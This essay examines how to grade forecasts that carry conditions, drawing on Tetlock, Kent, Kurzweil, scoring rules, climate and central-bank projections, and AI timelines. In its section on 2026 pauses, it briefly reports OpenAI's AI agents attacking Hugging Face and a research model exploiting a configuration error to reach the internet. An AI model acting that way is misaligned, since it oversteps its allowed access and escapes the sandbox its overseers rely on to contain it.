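In the second study, Tetlock asked experts to predict political events and questioned them again once the outcomes were known. They rated how sound their understanding of the basic forces at work had been, on a scale where nine meant complete confidence. Experts whose forecasts had come true gave average ratings of 6.5 to 7.6, depending on the topic. Those whose forecasts had failed gave 6.3 to 7.1, so being wrong had barely lowered their confidence.

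In a 1999 follow-up, Tetlock sorted experts' explanations for their failed forecasts into five types. Some experts said that the condition for their forecast had never really been met, as in "if the government had tried real shock therapy, it would have avoided hyperinflation". Others said that an unexpected event had broken the normal link between cause and effect, that the outcome had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Still others said that politics is so unpredictable that one failure should not count against their theory.

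Experts who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years often claimed that this had almost happened. They pointed to the hardliners' attempted coup in 1991, which they argued had nearly succeeded. Experts who had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue often said that they would have been right if not for two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

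Tetlock also measured the experts' "need for closure", a preference for settling quickly on a simple explanation and sticking to it. Experts who scored high on it were the most likely to deny that history could easily have gone differently when admitting it would have undermined their theory. They were also the most likely to insist that history nearly had gone differently when doing so would have rescued a forecast. In the follow-up, experts who had been more confident at the start defended themselves more. Among experts whose forecasts had failed, those who relied heavily on such defences tended to remain as confident as before, while the others became less confident.

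### When the excuse is correct

Tetlock warned against dismissing all this as self-deception. An expert might reject an alternative history because of her theory, but she might instead have adopted the theory because she already found such alternatives implausible. Any of the five explanations can also be true of a particular forecast. For example, the coup of 1991 did take place, and if somebody slows AI down, a forecaster who wrote "if nobody slows AI down" can correctly say that her condition was not met.

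How far a near miss excuses a forecaster depends on the probability she gave. If she gave the Soviet hardliners a 60% chance, their narrow failure should not surprise anyone. If she gave them 95%, she was claiming that even a narrow failure was very unlikely. One such failure could still be bad luck, but a series of them is hard to explain that way, even if each excuse sounds convincing on its own. Suppose she makes ten independent forecasts with 90% confidence and five of them fail. If her probabilities were right, the chance of at least five failures would be about 1 in 600.

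If she gives herself some credit for forecasts that almost came true, she should also take some away for those that almost failed. For example, if she forecast that a government would survive a vote and it survived by one, she should give herself less than full credit.

Claims that a condition was not met need a different check. "Real shock therapy" might mean a dozen policies, and an expert who defines it after hyperinflation has started can usually find one that the government left out. If she had named the policies beforehand, anyone could have checked whether the government adopted them.

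### Vague words as caveats

A vague word can protect a forecast as well as a list of exceptions can. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the report, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the report. They had all agreed on the wording, but their odds ranged from 20% to 80%.

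No attack came in 1951, which counted more against a board member who had meant 80% than against one who had meant 20%. But both had endorsed the same sentence, and since no member had published a number, any of them could have claimed afterwards to have meant 20%.

Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take six. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", disliked attaching numbers to words.

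People outside that 1950s committee also disagree about what such phrases mean. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed more than 1,700 people online about a list of them and reported the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. The probabilities people attached to "real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%. Intelligence analysts today might agree more closely, because the respondents were members of the public reading the phrases without context, but most readers of AI forecasts are members of the public too.

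### Leniency added by the grader

Even when a forecaster adds no caveats, a generous grader can supply them later. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues divided into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 judgements in total, each working through the statements in a random order. All of them judged at least ten statements, and one judged the whole list.

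| Verdict | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Impossible to classify | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers found Kurzweil right or roughly right in 42% of their judgements. The share of statements could differ, because different volunteers often judged the same one. One volunteer judged all 172 statements, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the figures by only about one percentage point.

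Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%) in assessments he had commissioned. He added that even the predictions counted as wrong were not all wrong. Armstrong and colleagues treat a commissioned assessment as a self-assessment unless there is strong reason to think the assessor was independent.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because they come from different lists, of 108, 147 and 172 items. A shorter list might combine several statements into one prediction or leave out some failures. Generosity in doubtful cases can't explain the whole gap, because Kurzweil's score rises only to 68% even if we count every "weakly false" and unclassifiable judgement by the volunteers as a success. The rest must come from the different lists or from statements that the volunteers thought plainly false and the commissioned assessors did not.

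The volunteers leniently counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, because Kurzweil had presumably picked 2009 only as a round ten years ahead. This seems reasonable, but his readers in 1999 couldn't have known that "2009" would mean "2011". The volunteers did have this rule before they started, and they applied it to every statement. A separate group, recruited through a website, judged 57% of the predictions false or weakly false, compared with 46% for these nine volunteers. Armstrong and colleagues trust that result less because the exercise was neither blinded nor randomized.

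They consider 42% an impressive score because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would use unused computing power across the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain.

### Four tests of a good caveat

A good caveat is one the forecaster states before anyone knows the outcome. The AI Futures Project stated "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" in advance, whereas the extra two years for Kurzweil were added afterwards. To think of caveats in time, a forecaster can imagine that her forecast has failed and ask why. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow tried something similar in 2001 with experts on the Cuban missile crisis. Those who had to consider how the crisis might have turned out differently thought violence had remained possible for longer than the other experts did. Imagining failure may therefore make a forecaster less confident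 as well as giving her caveats.

A grader should also be able to check a caveat without knowing the outcome. Suppose a grader in 2030 has read all the news of the past few years except anything about whether AI can write software. She could still decide whether anyone had deliberately slowed AI down, provided the forecaster had said whether, for example, one country's ban on one product would count. But she couldn't tell whether there had been a "surprise", because that depends on whether an event stopped AI from doing the coding.

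A caveat can pass both tests and still excuse almost any failure. "If interest rates, chip prices and electricity prices all stay within 1% of today's level until 2030" is easy to check but will almost certainly not hold. A caveat should therefore cover only a few named risks, and the forecaster should account for the others in her probability. If she gives B a 70% chance on the condition that nobody slows AI down, the remaining 30% covers recessions, technical dead ends and everything she has not thought of, so she doesn't need to add "barring surprises".

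Finally, the forecaster should say how likely the caveat is to apply. Readers need this probability to work out an unconditional forecast. It also makes the caveat itself a forecast, which can be badly calibrated. Suppose she publishes 20 forecasts, each with an exception that she gives a 5% chance of applying. She should expect about one exception to apply. If she invokes ten, she has either underestimated how often such things happen or is using her exceptions to excuse forecasts that were wrong.

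## Scoring a forecast when its conditions fail

The forecast "AI has a 70% chance of doing all the coding by 2030 if nobody slows it down" is void if somebody deliberately slows AI down. This rule is fair, but it also lets a forecaster avoid being scored by choosing conditions that will almost never be met.

Suppose a forecaster writes, "If the United States and China merge their AI programmes next year, AI will do all the coding by 2030." She risks very little with this bold-sounding forecast, because the merger almost certainly won't happen. If she publishes 100 such forecasts, each with a condition that has a 5% chance of holding, a grader can expect to score about five, which is too few to measure her calibration. She can also choose a condition that is likely to fail if the predicted outcome doesn't happen. For example, "If AI keeps improving at this year's pace" will be false in many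 of the futures where AI can't do all the coding by 2030, so in those futures her forecast will be void instead of wrong.

Voiding a forecast when its condition fails does not in itself give the forecaster a reason to lie. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still works if the grader applies it only with some probability. If the forecaster has a 60% chance of being scored, the expected reward for every answer shrinks to 60% of what it was, so the same answer is still best. Researchers could, for example, ask experts which of ten studies would hold up if repeated, and then repeat only one.

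A forecaster who is scored only if a condition holds has less reason to work hard when that condition is unlikely. Suppose a week of research costs her $50 and would raise her expected reward by $100 if she were sure of being scored. With a 60% chance of being scored, the research is worth $60 and she does it, but with a 5% chance it is worth only $5, so she guesses instead.

A forecaster has an incentive to be dishonest when the outcome she is forecasting decides whether she gets paid. In an example of Lehmann's, a manager asks an adviser for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and will pay her when the quarter is over. If the firm goes bankrupt, she gets nothing regardless of her answer, so her best answer is zero whatever she believes. Forecasts of global catastrophes have the same problem, since a payment due after a catastrophe would motivate few experts.

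### Scoring the condition as well

A grader can make unlikely conditions less attractive by also asking for P(A), the probability that the condition holds. The logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, suits this well. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the sign reversed, it becomes a penalty in bits, and lower is better. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the score for the joint claim splits into two parts:

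log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B given A)

The first part scores her forecast of whether there would be a slowdown, and the second scores her forecast of what AI would do without one. If she has also given P(B given not-A), the same split works for futures with a slowdown. The table shows her penalties in the running example, where P(A) is 0.6, P(B given A) is 0.7 and P(B given not-A) is 0.2.

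| What happens | Her probability | Penalty for the slowdown forecast | Penalty for the coding forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, AI does the coding | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| No slowdown, AI does not | 0.18 | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.47 |
| Slowdown, AI does the coding anyway | 0.08 | 1.32 | 2.32 | 3.64 |
| Slowdown, AI does not | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 1.64 |

(The second total differs from the sum of its parts because of rounding.)

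If she publishes only P(A) and P(B given A), a slowdown still brings her a penalty of 1.32 bits. A rival who gave A (no slowdown) a 90% chance would get a penalty of 3.32 bits. If nobody slows AI down, the penalty for P(A) is only 0.15 bits for the rival and 0.74 bits for her. Someone who treats "no slowdown" as certain has given A a probability of 1, so a slowdown would bring an infinite penalty.

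A forecaster who is also scored on the probability of her condition can't pass off an unlikely condition as a likely one without risking a penalty. If a merger of the American and Chinese programmes has a 1% chance and she claims 60%, her penalty will probably be 1.32 bits. If she says 1%, it will probably be only 0.01 bits, but readers can then see that her forecast about coding has only a 1% chance of applying. Her low penalty shows only that she knew the merger was unlikely, as everyone did. Graders should therefore compare her with other people who answered the same questions, not with people who chose different conditions.

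Scoring P(A) only partly makes up for voiding the conditional forecast. Suppose another forecaster also gives A a 60% chance but thinks AI has only a 10% chance of doing the coding if there is no slowdown. If there is a slowdown, both forecasters get a penalty of 1.32 bits, despite their large disagreement about the technology. Asking for P(B given not-A) would test their views of the technology under a slowdown, but not their published forecasts of 70% and 10%.

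### Forecasts that change what happens

So far the forecaster has had no influence on whether her condition holds. But a government that reads "70% if nobody slows it down" might be alarmed enough to slow AI down. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study such "performative" forecasts, which affect the outcomes they are about. They prove that if a forecast has no such influence, a forecaster scored only on the condition that occurs still does best by reporting what she believes. If the forecast does have influence, there may be no correct forecast.

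In their main example, policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecaster puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. If she forecasts 90%, policymakers impose distancing and there are few cases, so the true chance was zero. If she forecasts 30%, they do nothing and there are many cases, so the true chance was 100%. Any probability she publishes will be wrong because of how policymakers respond to it.

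She can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts: there will certainly be many cases without distancing, and certainly few with it. The policymakers read both, choose distancing, and see few cases, as she predicted for that choice.

This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy. If people also read her forecast and voluntarily stay at home, her figure for "no distancing" may be wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only what influences what, we can't be sure a correct forecast exists unless its conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. "Nobody slows AI down" blocks one route, but a forecast of 70% might also persuade investors to put more money into AI, which would make automated coding more likely without any change in policy.

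(Their main results also assume that nothing else affects both the condition and the outcome, so observed and imposed conditions give the same probabilities.)

Boeken and colleagues mention in a footnote that one group of Covid forecasters avoided this problem more simply. The group forecast cases in Germany and Poland only a short time ahead, before any new policy could have much effect on the figures. A forecast for 2030 can't avoid the problem this way, because new policies have time to take effect before then.

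Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, part of it may be impossible to check. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast "observationally correct" if it is right for every condition that could still occur after its publication, and "counterfactually correct" if it is right for the conditions that no longer can. In the epidemic example, the policymakers are certain to choose distancing once they have read the forecast. If the forecaster had put the chance of many cases without distancing at 60% when it was really 100%, they would still have chosen distancing, and no later data could have revealed her mistake.

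### How a lie can earn a better score

A forecaster who can influence the condition may score better by lying, even under a proper scoring rule. Boeken and colleagues imagine two roads, one where traffic is hard to predict and one where it is easy. By predicting a terrible jam on the first road, a forecaster can send all the drivers to the second. She gets a good score for accurately forecasting traffic on the second road, and nobody discovers her lie because nobody takes the first.

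They also give a numerical version, which we can illustrate with a minister choosing between two training schemes. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%. The minister will pick whichever has the higher forecast chance of success. The grader uses the Brier score, another proper scoring rule, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

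If the forecaster is honest, the minister picks the first scheme. Her forecast of 0.5 misses by 0.5 whether it succeeds or fails, so her penalty is 0.25. If she instead reports 20% for the first scheme and 25% for the second, the minister picks the second. Her expected penalty is now

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19

Her lie has improved her score and halved the chance of success. Also asking her to forecast which scheme the minister will choose would not fix this, because she already knows and would get a perfect score on that question too.

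Here she lied only about the scheme that the minister rejected. A forecaster can also score better by misreporting the one he chooses. Suppose an honest forecast always leads to an option with an unpredictable result, and a slightly wrong one leads to an option with a predictable result. The wrong forecast may score better despite its error. Boeken and colleagues use such cases to prove that no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honesty if the grader doesn't know how people will react to the forecast. This holds even if the forecast affects the outcome only through its effect on the condition.

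### Restoring the incentive to be honest

One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. If she earns $1 when the minister's scheme succeeds and nothing when it fails, she expects 50 cents from the first scheme and 25 from the second, so she wants him to choose the first. But she could also get him to choose it by reporting chances of 90% and 10% instead of 50% and 25%. To get an accurate figure for the chosen scheme, Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the 25-cent difference in what she expects from the two schemes, so that she still prefers the first. If it is at most 20 cents, she can expect no more than 45 cents from the second scheme, which is less than she expects from the first without any bonus.

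This requires the minister to know what he wants, to choose whichever option looks best given the forecast, and to know the smallest possible gap between two options. It may suit a company choosing between two advertisements, but it is much harder to see how a government would agree on the value of slowing AI down, let alone pay a forecaster a share of that value.

The second remedy removes the reward for steering people towards predictable outcomes. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier penalty is

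(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures the forecaster's error and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome was. Her forecast for whichever scheme the minister chose was accurate whether or not she lied, so her error was zero in both cases. Lying only lowered the second term, from 0.25 to 0.19. If the grader subtracts that term, she gains nothing by lying.

To subtract it, the grader has to estimate p, which takes repeated cases. If the minister runs the scheme in 20 towns, the share that succeed gives an estimate. Boeken and colleagues provide a formula that is right on average with as few as two cases of each condition that occurs. But there will be only one case of whether AI does all the coding by 2030. Even with many cases, the method removes the reward for lying about the rejected scheme but adds no penalty.

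An older method does penalize that lie. The minister chooses partly at random, and the grader divides each score by the probability that the chosen scheme had of being picked. If a scheme with a 5% chance is chosen, its score is therefore multiplied by 20. The grader must know these probabilities, and every scheme must have some chance of being chosen, as in dynomight's proposal to roll a die before a decision.

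If an outcome can never be observed, a grader can compare forecasters with one another. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such methods. In "reciprocal scoring", members of one group earn more if their group's median answer is close to another group's median. In a trial with 1,284 online participants, some were asked for forecasts, and others were told that they would earn most by predicting superforecasters' answers. The latter were significantly more accurate. However, the trial used a separate team of superforecasters as the standard, so it did not test two ordinary groups predicting each other.

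Lehmann finds the evidence for these methods sparse and weak overall, and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. Rewarding agreement can also discourage people from reporting what only they know. In the simplest version, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a photograph should just call it a "lynx", because the other player will probably say that. An engineer with private knowledge of an AI company's progress could similarly be tempted to give the forecast that others will probably give.

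### Correcting climate projections

If a forecast comes from a model, a grader may not have to void it when a condition fails. She can enter the conditions that actually occurred into the model and check whether its output matches what happened. Climate scientists have done this with projections that are now decades old.

A climate projection depends on the physics in the model and on assumptions about future emissions. Some early modellers assumed that the air would contain 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, roughly 40 more than it did. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, explains that a model with this assumption would have predicted the wrong amount of warming even if its physics had been perfect.

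Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared projected warming with actual warming. They then corrected for "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers. To do this, they compared each model's warming per unit of forcing with the real ratio. A projection passed if uncertainty in the data could explain the difference.

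Ten of the 17 projections passed the first test, and 14 passed after the correction. In eight of the 17, the modeled forcing was clearly stronger or weaker than the real forcing, so a grader who voided every projection with a wrong assumption would have thrown out nearly half.

The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 model, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. Hansen gave three emissions scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%. But its forcing also rose 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen had expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Once corrected for this difference, the projection was consistent with the observed warming. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that the model still produced about a fifth too much warming per unit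 of forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection closely matched the observed warming, but only because two errors roughly cancelled. Like several models of that time, it ignored the delay while the oceans absorb heat, which made it too sensitive. It also left out every driver except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too weak. The projection failed after the correction, but five others that had failed now passed, so the total that passed rose from ten to 14.

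Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, even though more projections passed after it.

The correction itself assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing. In Hansen's low-emissions Scenario C, forcing stopped growing after 2000, while real forcing continued to rise. Scenario C failed after the correction, although Scenarios A and B, from the same model, passed. Hausfather and colleagues take this as a limit of their method, which works poorly when the assumed conditions are very different from the real ones. To grade Scenario C, someone would have to rerun the old model with the real emissions.

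### Correcting central-bank forecasts

Central banks often forecast inflation on the assumption that interest rates will follow a particular path. If the forecast shows inflation rising too fast, the bank may raise rates above that path, and the assumption fails because of the forecast. Rates rarely follow the assumed path exactly, so a grader who voided every forecast whose assumption didn't hold exactly would void nearly all of them.

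The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) shows how a bank can check a forecast whose assumptions failed. The Bank takes its path for interest rates from financial markets, even when its own policymakers expect something different, and also assumes paths for energy prices, exchange rates and government policy. In late 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, more than eight percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and energy prices had soared. When staff reran the model with actual energy prices, they found that these accounted for about half of the error. Other global factors explained most of the rest. Interest rates also rose further than the Bank had assumed, which on its own would have made inflation lower than forecast.

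These corrections did not explain all of the Bank's errors. After 2022 its medium-term forecasts of inflation and wages were repeatedly too low, and shocks from abroad could not fully account for that. Staff suspect that higher prices raised wages more than the model assumed, or that firms had changed how they set prices and wages.

The Bank of England also compared its forecasts with those of outside forecasters and simpler models. The same surprises affected all of these forecasts, so the comparison did not require deciding which surprises excused an error. Over the decade to 2025, the Bank did at least as well as the outside forecasters on average, though a simple statistical model beat it on unemployment up to a year ahead.

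Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, devised a test for central banks that publish only a conditional forecast. The usual test checks whether a forecast is "efficient", meaning that nothing known at the time could have predicted its error. This is unfair to a conditional forecast. Suppose a central bank's staff assume that interest rates will stay at 4% but expect 5%, and think the extra point would lower inflation by 0.3 points. Their published inflation forecast will be 0.3 points higher than what they expect, and anyone who knows that rates are likely to rise can predict the error.

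Faust and Wright assume that the gap between the published forecast and the bank's real expectation depends on how far the assumed interest rates are from the expected ones:

published forecast − real expectation = sum of β × (assumed rate − expected rate)

The sum runs over the quarters up to the forecast date, and each β is the effect of a one-point difference in rates. In the example, β is −0.3 and the difference is −1, so their product is 0.3. The test estimates these effects from past forecasts, removes the part of each error they explain, and checks whether anything known when the forecast was made predicts the rest. The expected rates are hard to obtain because banks often keep them private. Faust and Wright first assumed that the banks expected the same rates as the financial markets.

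They applied the test to 85 forecasts by US Federal Reserve staff and 22 by the Bank of England. Using the markets' expectations, they found that both banks' forecasts were inefficient. Some of the results were stronger than those of the usual test, because removing the effect of the interest-rate assumption left less noise. Ignoring a condition can therefore hide a forecaster's mistakes, as well as suggest mistakes that weren't made. But the Federal Reserve's avoidable errors looked modest.

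Faust and Wright thought the assumption that banks and markets agree was too strong, so they also tried a method that doesn't require it. With this method, they found some evidence against the Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth in the current and next quarter, weak evidence against its inflation forecasts, and none against the Bank of England's forecasts. There were only 22 Bank of England forecasts, which was probably too few to show much.

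They also mention a sign that the Bank of England may not have taken its own condition seriously. In those years its forecasts assumed constant interest rates and tended to show inflation returning to the target within two years. If policymakers had expected that, they would never have needed to change rates, but they changed them often.

In the published version (2008), Faust and Wright argue that inefficiency may go unnoticed for longer when banks publish conditional forecasts, because testing such forecasts takes stronger assumptions. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) concludes that if a bank cannot reveal the interest rates it expects, it should publish an unconditional forecast from its model instead of relying on an assumption that may be inappropriate.

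### What a corrected forecast proves

When a forecast fits the outcome after we correct for the actual conditions, we learn that the model responded correctly to those conditions. *Evaluating conditional forecasts from vector autoregressions* uses the same idea in a formal test, giving a model the actual future values of some variables to check whether its equations are sound. But a good fit after correction does not show that the forecast was useful when it came out. An engineer who designed a sea wall for Scenario B in 1988 would have prepared for 54% too much warming, even though Hansen's physics was roughly right. The model was more useful to a government choosing how much to limit emissions, because the government wanted to know how the climate would respond to each choice.

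The forecaster in the running example could try the same defence after a slowdown. Suppose her model predicts progress from the growth of computing power, and the slowdown halves that growth. She reruns the model with the lower growth, and the chance of automated coding by 2030 falls from 70% to 25%. Coding is not automated by then. That outcome is consistent with a forecast of 25%, but it would also be consistent with 5% or 45%. She has only one yes-or-no outcome to check her model against, whereas climate scientists had decades of temperatures to compare with each projection. Her model would be easier to check if it also predicted something measurable every year, such as how long a programming task AI can complete.

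She also has a lot of freedom in choosing what to correct. Suppose her model is worthless, but she can think of five plausible corrections, each with an independent 20% chance of making the forecast match the outcome by luck. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If she reports only a correction that worked, her readers will think that the model has passed a difficult test.

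Some corrections also remove errors that the forecast should be judged on. If the Bank of England corrected its inflation forecasts for the wages that firms actually paid, much of the remaining error would vanish, but its model is supposed to predict wages. Correcting a forecast of automated coding for "the actual rate of AI progress" would have the same problem. A forecaster should correct only for things that the model took as given rather than predicted.

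She can limit her freedom by saying in advance which inputs she will correct and where the real figures will come from, and by publishing the model so that others can run it. She should then apply the same correction to her successes, which is how Mitchell's projection was found to be lucky. Hausfather and colleagues applied one formula to all 17 projections, which left little room to favour any one projection, although one of the four researchers works at the institute that built Hansen's model. The Bank of England was judging its own forecasts and used different methods for different errors, so readers have to trust its staff more.

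A grader who corrects a forecast's result for failed conditions should also publish the uncorrected result. The sixth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this in the figure *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, which plots old projections against time in one panel and against forcing in the other. An engineer can use the first panel to see how far off the published projections were, and a climate modeller can use the second to see how much of the error came from the models' physics.

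## AI forecasts given under a stated condition

Climate scientists could measure how far real emissions differed from those a modeller had assumed, but AI forecasts often depend on conditions that are much harder to measure. On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project adopted the condition that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its most advanced training.

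### What the condition adds and removes

Before August, two of the group's members could forecast the same date while disagreeing about AI. Suppose both expected AI to take over a leading company's coding in 2029, but only one had added a year in case governments intervened. Under the new condition, that member would say 2028 and the other would still say 2029, so readers could see that they disagree about the technology.

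The group justified the change by saying that a forecast of this kind is more informative than one that tries to allow for every possible slowdown. A slowdown could be anything from a month's pause at one company to a ten-year treaty. A forecaster who included them all would have to estimate the chance and effect of each, and a reader who saw only the final date could not tell how much it depended on her opinion of governments. The members are also badly placed to forecast the politics because they are trying to influence it, so an unconditional date would partly be a forecast of their own success. They had recently published a plan involving an international agreement on AI, as well as proposals for US regulation.

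Someone deciding whether to train as a programmer needs to know when AI will take over coding under whatever laws governments actually pass. Brendan Halstead, one of the update's authors, gives a 60% chance that this will happen at a leading company by January 2030 if progress goes at full speed. A prospective programmer who sees a 50% chance of full speed until then could put the overall probability anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how likely she thinks it is if progress slows.

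The new condition also makes it harder to compare the group's dates over time. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts were slightly earlier still. If a member had been allowing for slowdowns in April, part of the change since then could come from the new condition rather than from any news about AI. All of it would reflect new evidence or better modelling if the member had always assumed full speed, but the group did not name the members who had.

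Taken literally, the August condition has probably never held. Companies test their models for safety, obey privacy laws and serve customers with computing power they could use for research. The authors presumably meant something looser, since their only example of a departure from full speed was government intervention. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" instead, which permits small delays, but a grader has to decide how large a delay is substantial.

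### Whether the pauses of 2026 broke the condition

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the August pause. In July the company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

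In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

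No government ordered any of this, so the condition held if it meant only "no government intervention". If it meant full technical speed, it failed, and may already have been false when the group published it. Under the November wording, the pauses were certainly deliberate, but whether they were substantial depends on how much they delayed progress.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 2% of the time between the August update and January 2030. The delay to its research could be shorter, because staff could prepare experiments while they waited. It could also be longer, because OpenAI barred its research environments from the internet before it restarted training, and working without access may be slower. The AI Futures Project's milestone depends on whichever company is ahead, so a pause at OpenAI would not delay it if Anthropic was leading and kept working.

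A grader might look for evidence in the METR report that surprised the forecasters in November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, which makes a large slowdown at Anthropic less plausible but does not rule out a small one. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, but a grader needs to compare it with the pace Anthropic would have reached without a pause. If that was 2.2 times the old rate, the pause slowed Anthropic even though it was moving about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can't determine whether this happened, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

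OpenAI has since suggested a measure that might help. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published figures on how the "perplexity" of its models has improved over time, and proposed that the industry use this measure to pace itself. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. A grader could check whether it was falling more slowly than before. But OpenAI's figures cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The September pause stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, so the figures probably wouldn't have shown it. A chip shortage would also slow the fall in perplexity, even though it isn't a deliberate slowdown.

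In the following weeks forecasters wrote as though a slowdown had not yet happened. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause on 10 November, which suggests they did not think one had already taken place over the summer and autumn. On 18 November Zvi wrote that the dates would move later *if* companies or governments chose to pace or pause development. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which listed steps his company had taken on its own. If such steps begin to delay development by months, graders will have to reconsider whether the condition holds.

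### Scoring the August forecast

It is more sensible to treat the August condition as met so far than to read it literally and void Halstead's 60% because of a delay of a few weeks. He gives AI a 60% chance of taking over the coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, so the probability rises by about four points a year. If the pauses delayed everything by 25 days, his 60% should have been about 59.7%. Even if the probability rises three times as fast around 2030, the difference is less than one point.

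Longer delays are harder to deal with. If a law stopped frontier training for a year, a grader could move the deadline from January 2030 to January 2031. This would be fair if the law shifted every later event by a year, but chips and ideas would accumulate during the halt, and progress might be unusually fast when training resumed. After a long enough halt, nobody could say what date would correspond to January 2030, and the forecast should be void.

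To keep a forecaster honest, the grader has to treat every slowdown of the same size alike, whatever AI turns out to be able to do. Suppose the grader instead voids the forecast if AI falls short after a slowdown, but counts it as a success if AI takes over the coding by 2030 despite one, because AI would almost certainly have done so without the slowdown. In the running example, AI does the coding in 42 futures without a slowdown and 8 with one, and falls short in 18 without a slowdown. The grader would score these 68 futures and count 50 of them, or 74%, as successes. A forecaster who believed AI had a 70% chance of doing the coding without a slowdown would then expect a better score if she said 74%.

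The group could avoid most of these difficulties by putting a number in the condition. For example, the forecast could apply if laws and voluntary pauses halt the leading company's training of its best models for no more than 90 days in total before 2030. If OpenAI was the leader, its two pauses would have used up 25 of those days.

Graders should also avoid judging forecasters too harshly. In *AI #194*, Zvi expects critics to declare everyone who warned about 2027 discredited if the year passes normally. He compares this with the 2016 US presidential election, when Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credit, and Zvi thinks the same should apply to people who warned about 2027. If nothing happens in 2027, a forecaster who gave it a 60% chance would be penalized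 1.3 bits on the logarithmic score, compared with 6.6 bits for one who gave it 99%. Both forecasts assume no long pause, so neither should be scored if companies agree to one in 2027.

### "Given that this model is right"

With Halstead's settings, the group's computer model gave a 70% chance that AI would take over the coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The model's 70% is conditional on both the model being right and progress going at full speed, whereas his 60% is conditional only on full-speed progress.

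We can work out what this adjustment might imply. Let m be the chance that the model is right, and q the chance of automated coding by January 2030 if it is wrong. Then

0.60 = m × 0.70 + (1 − m) × q

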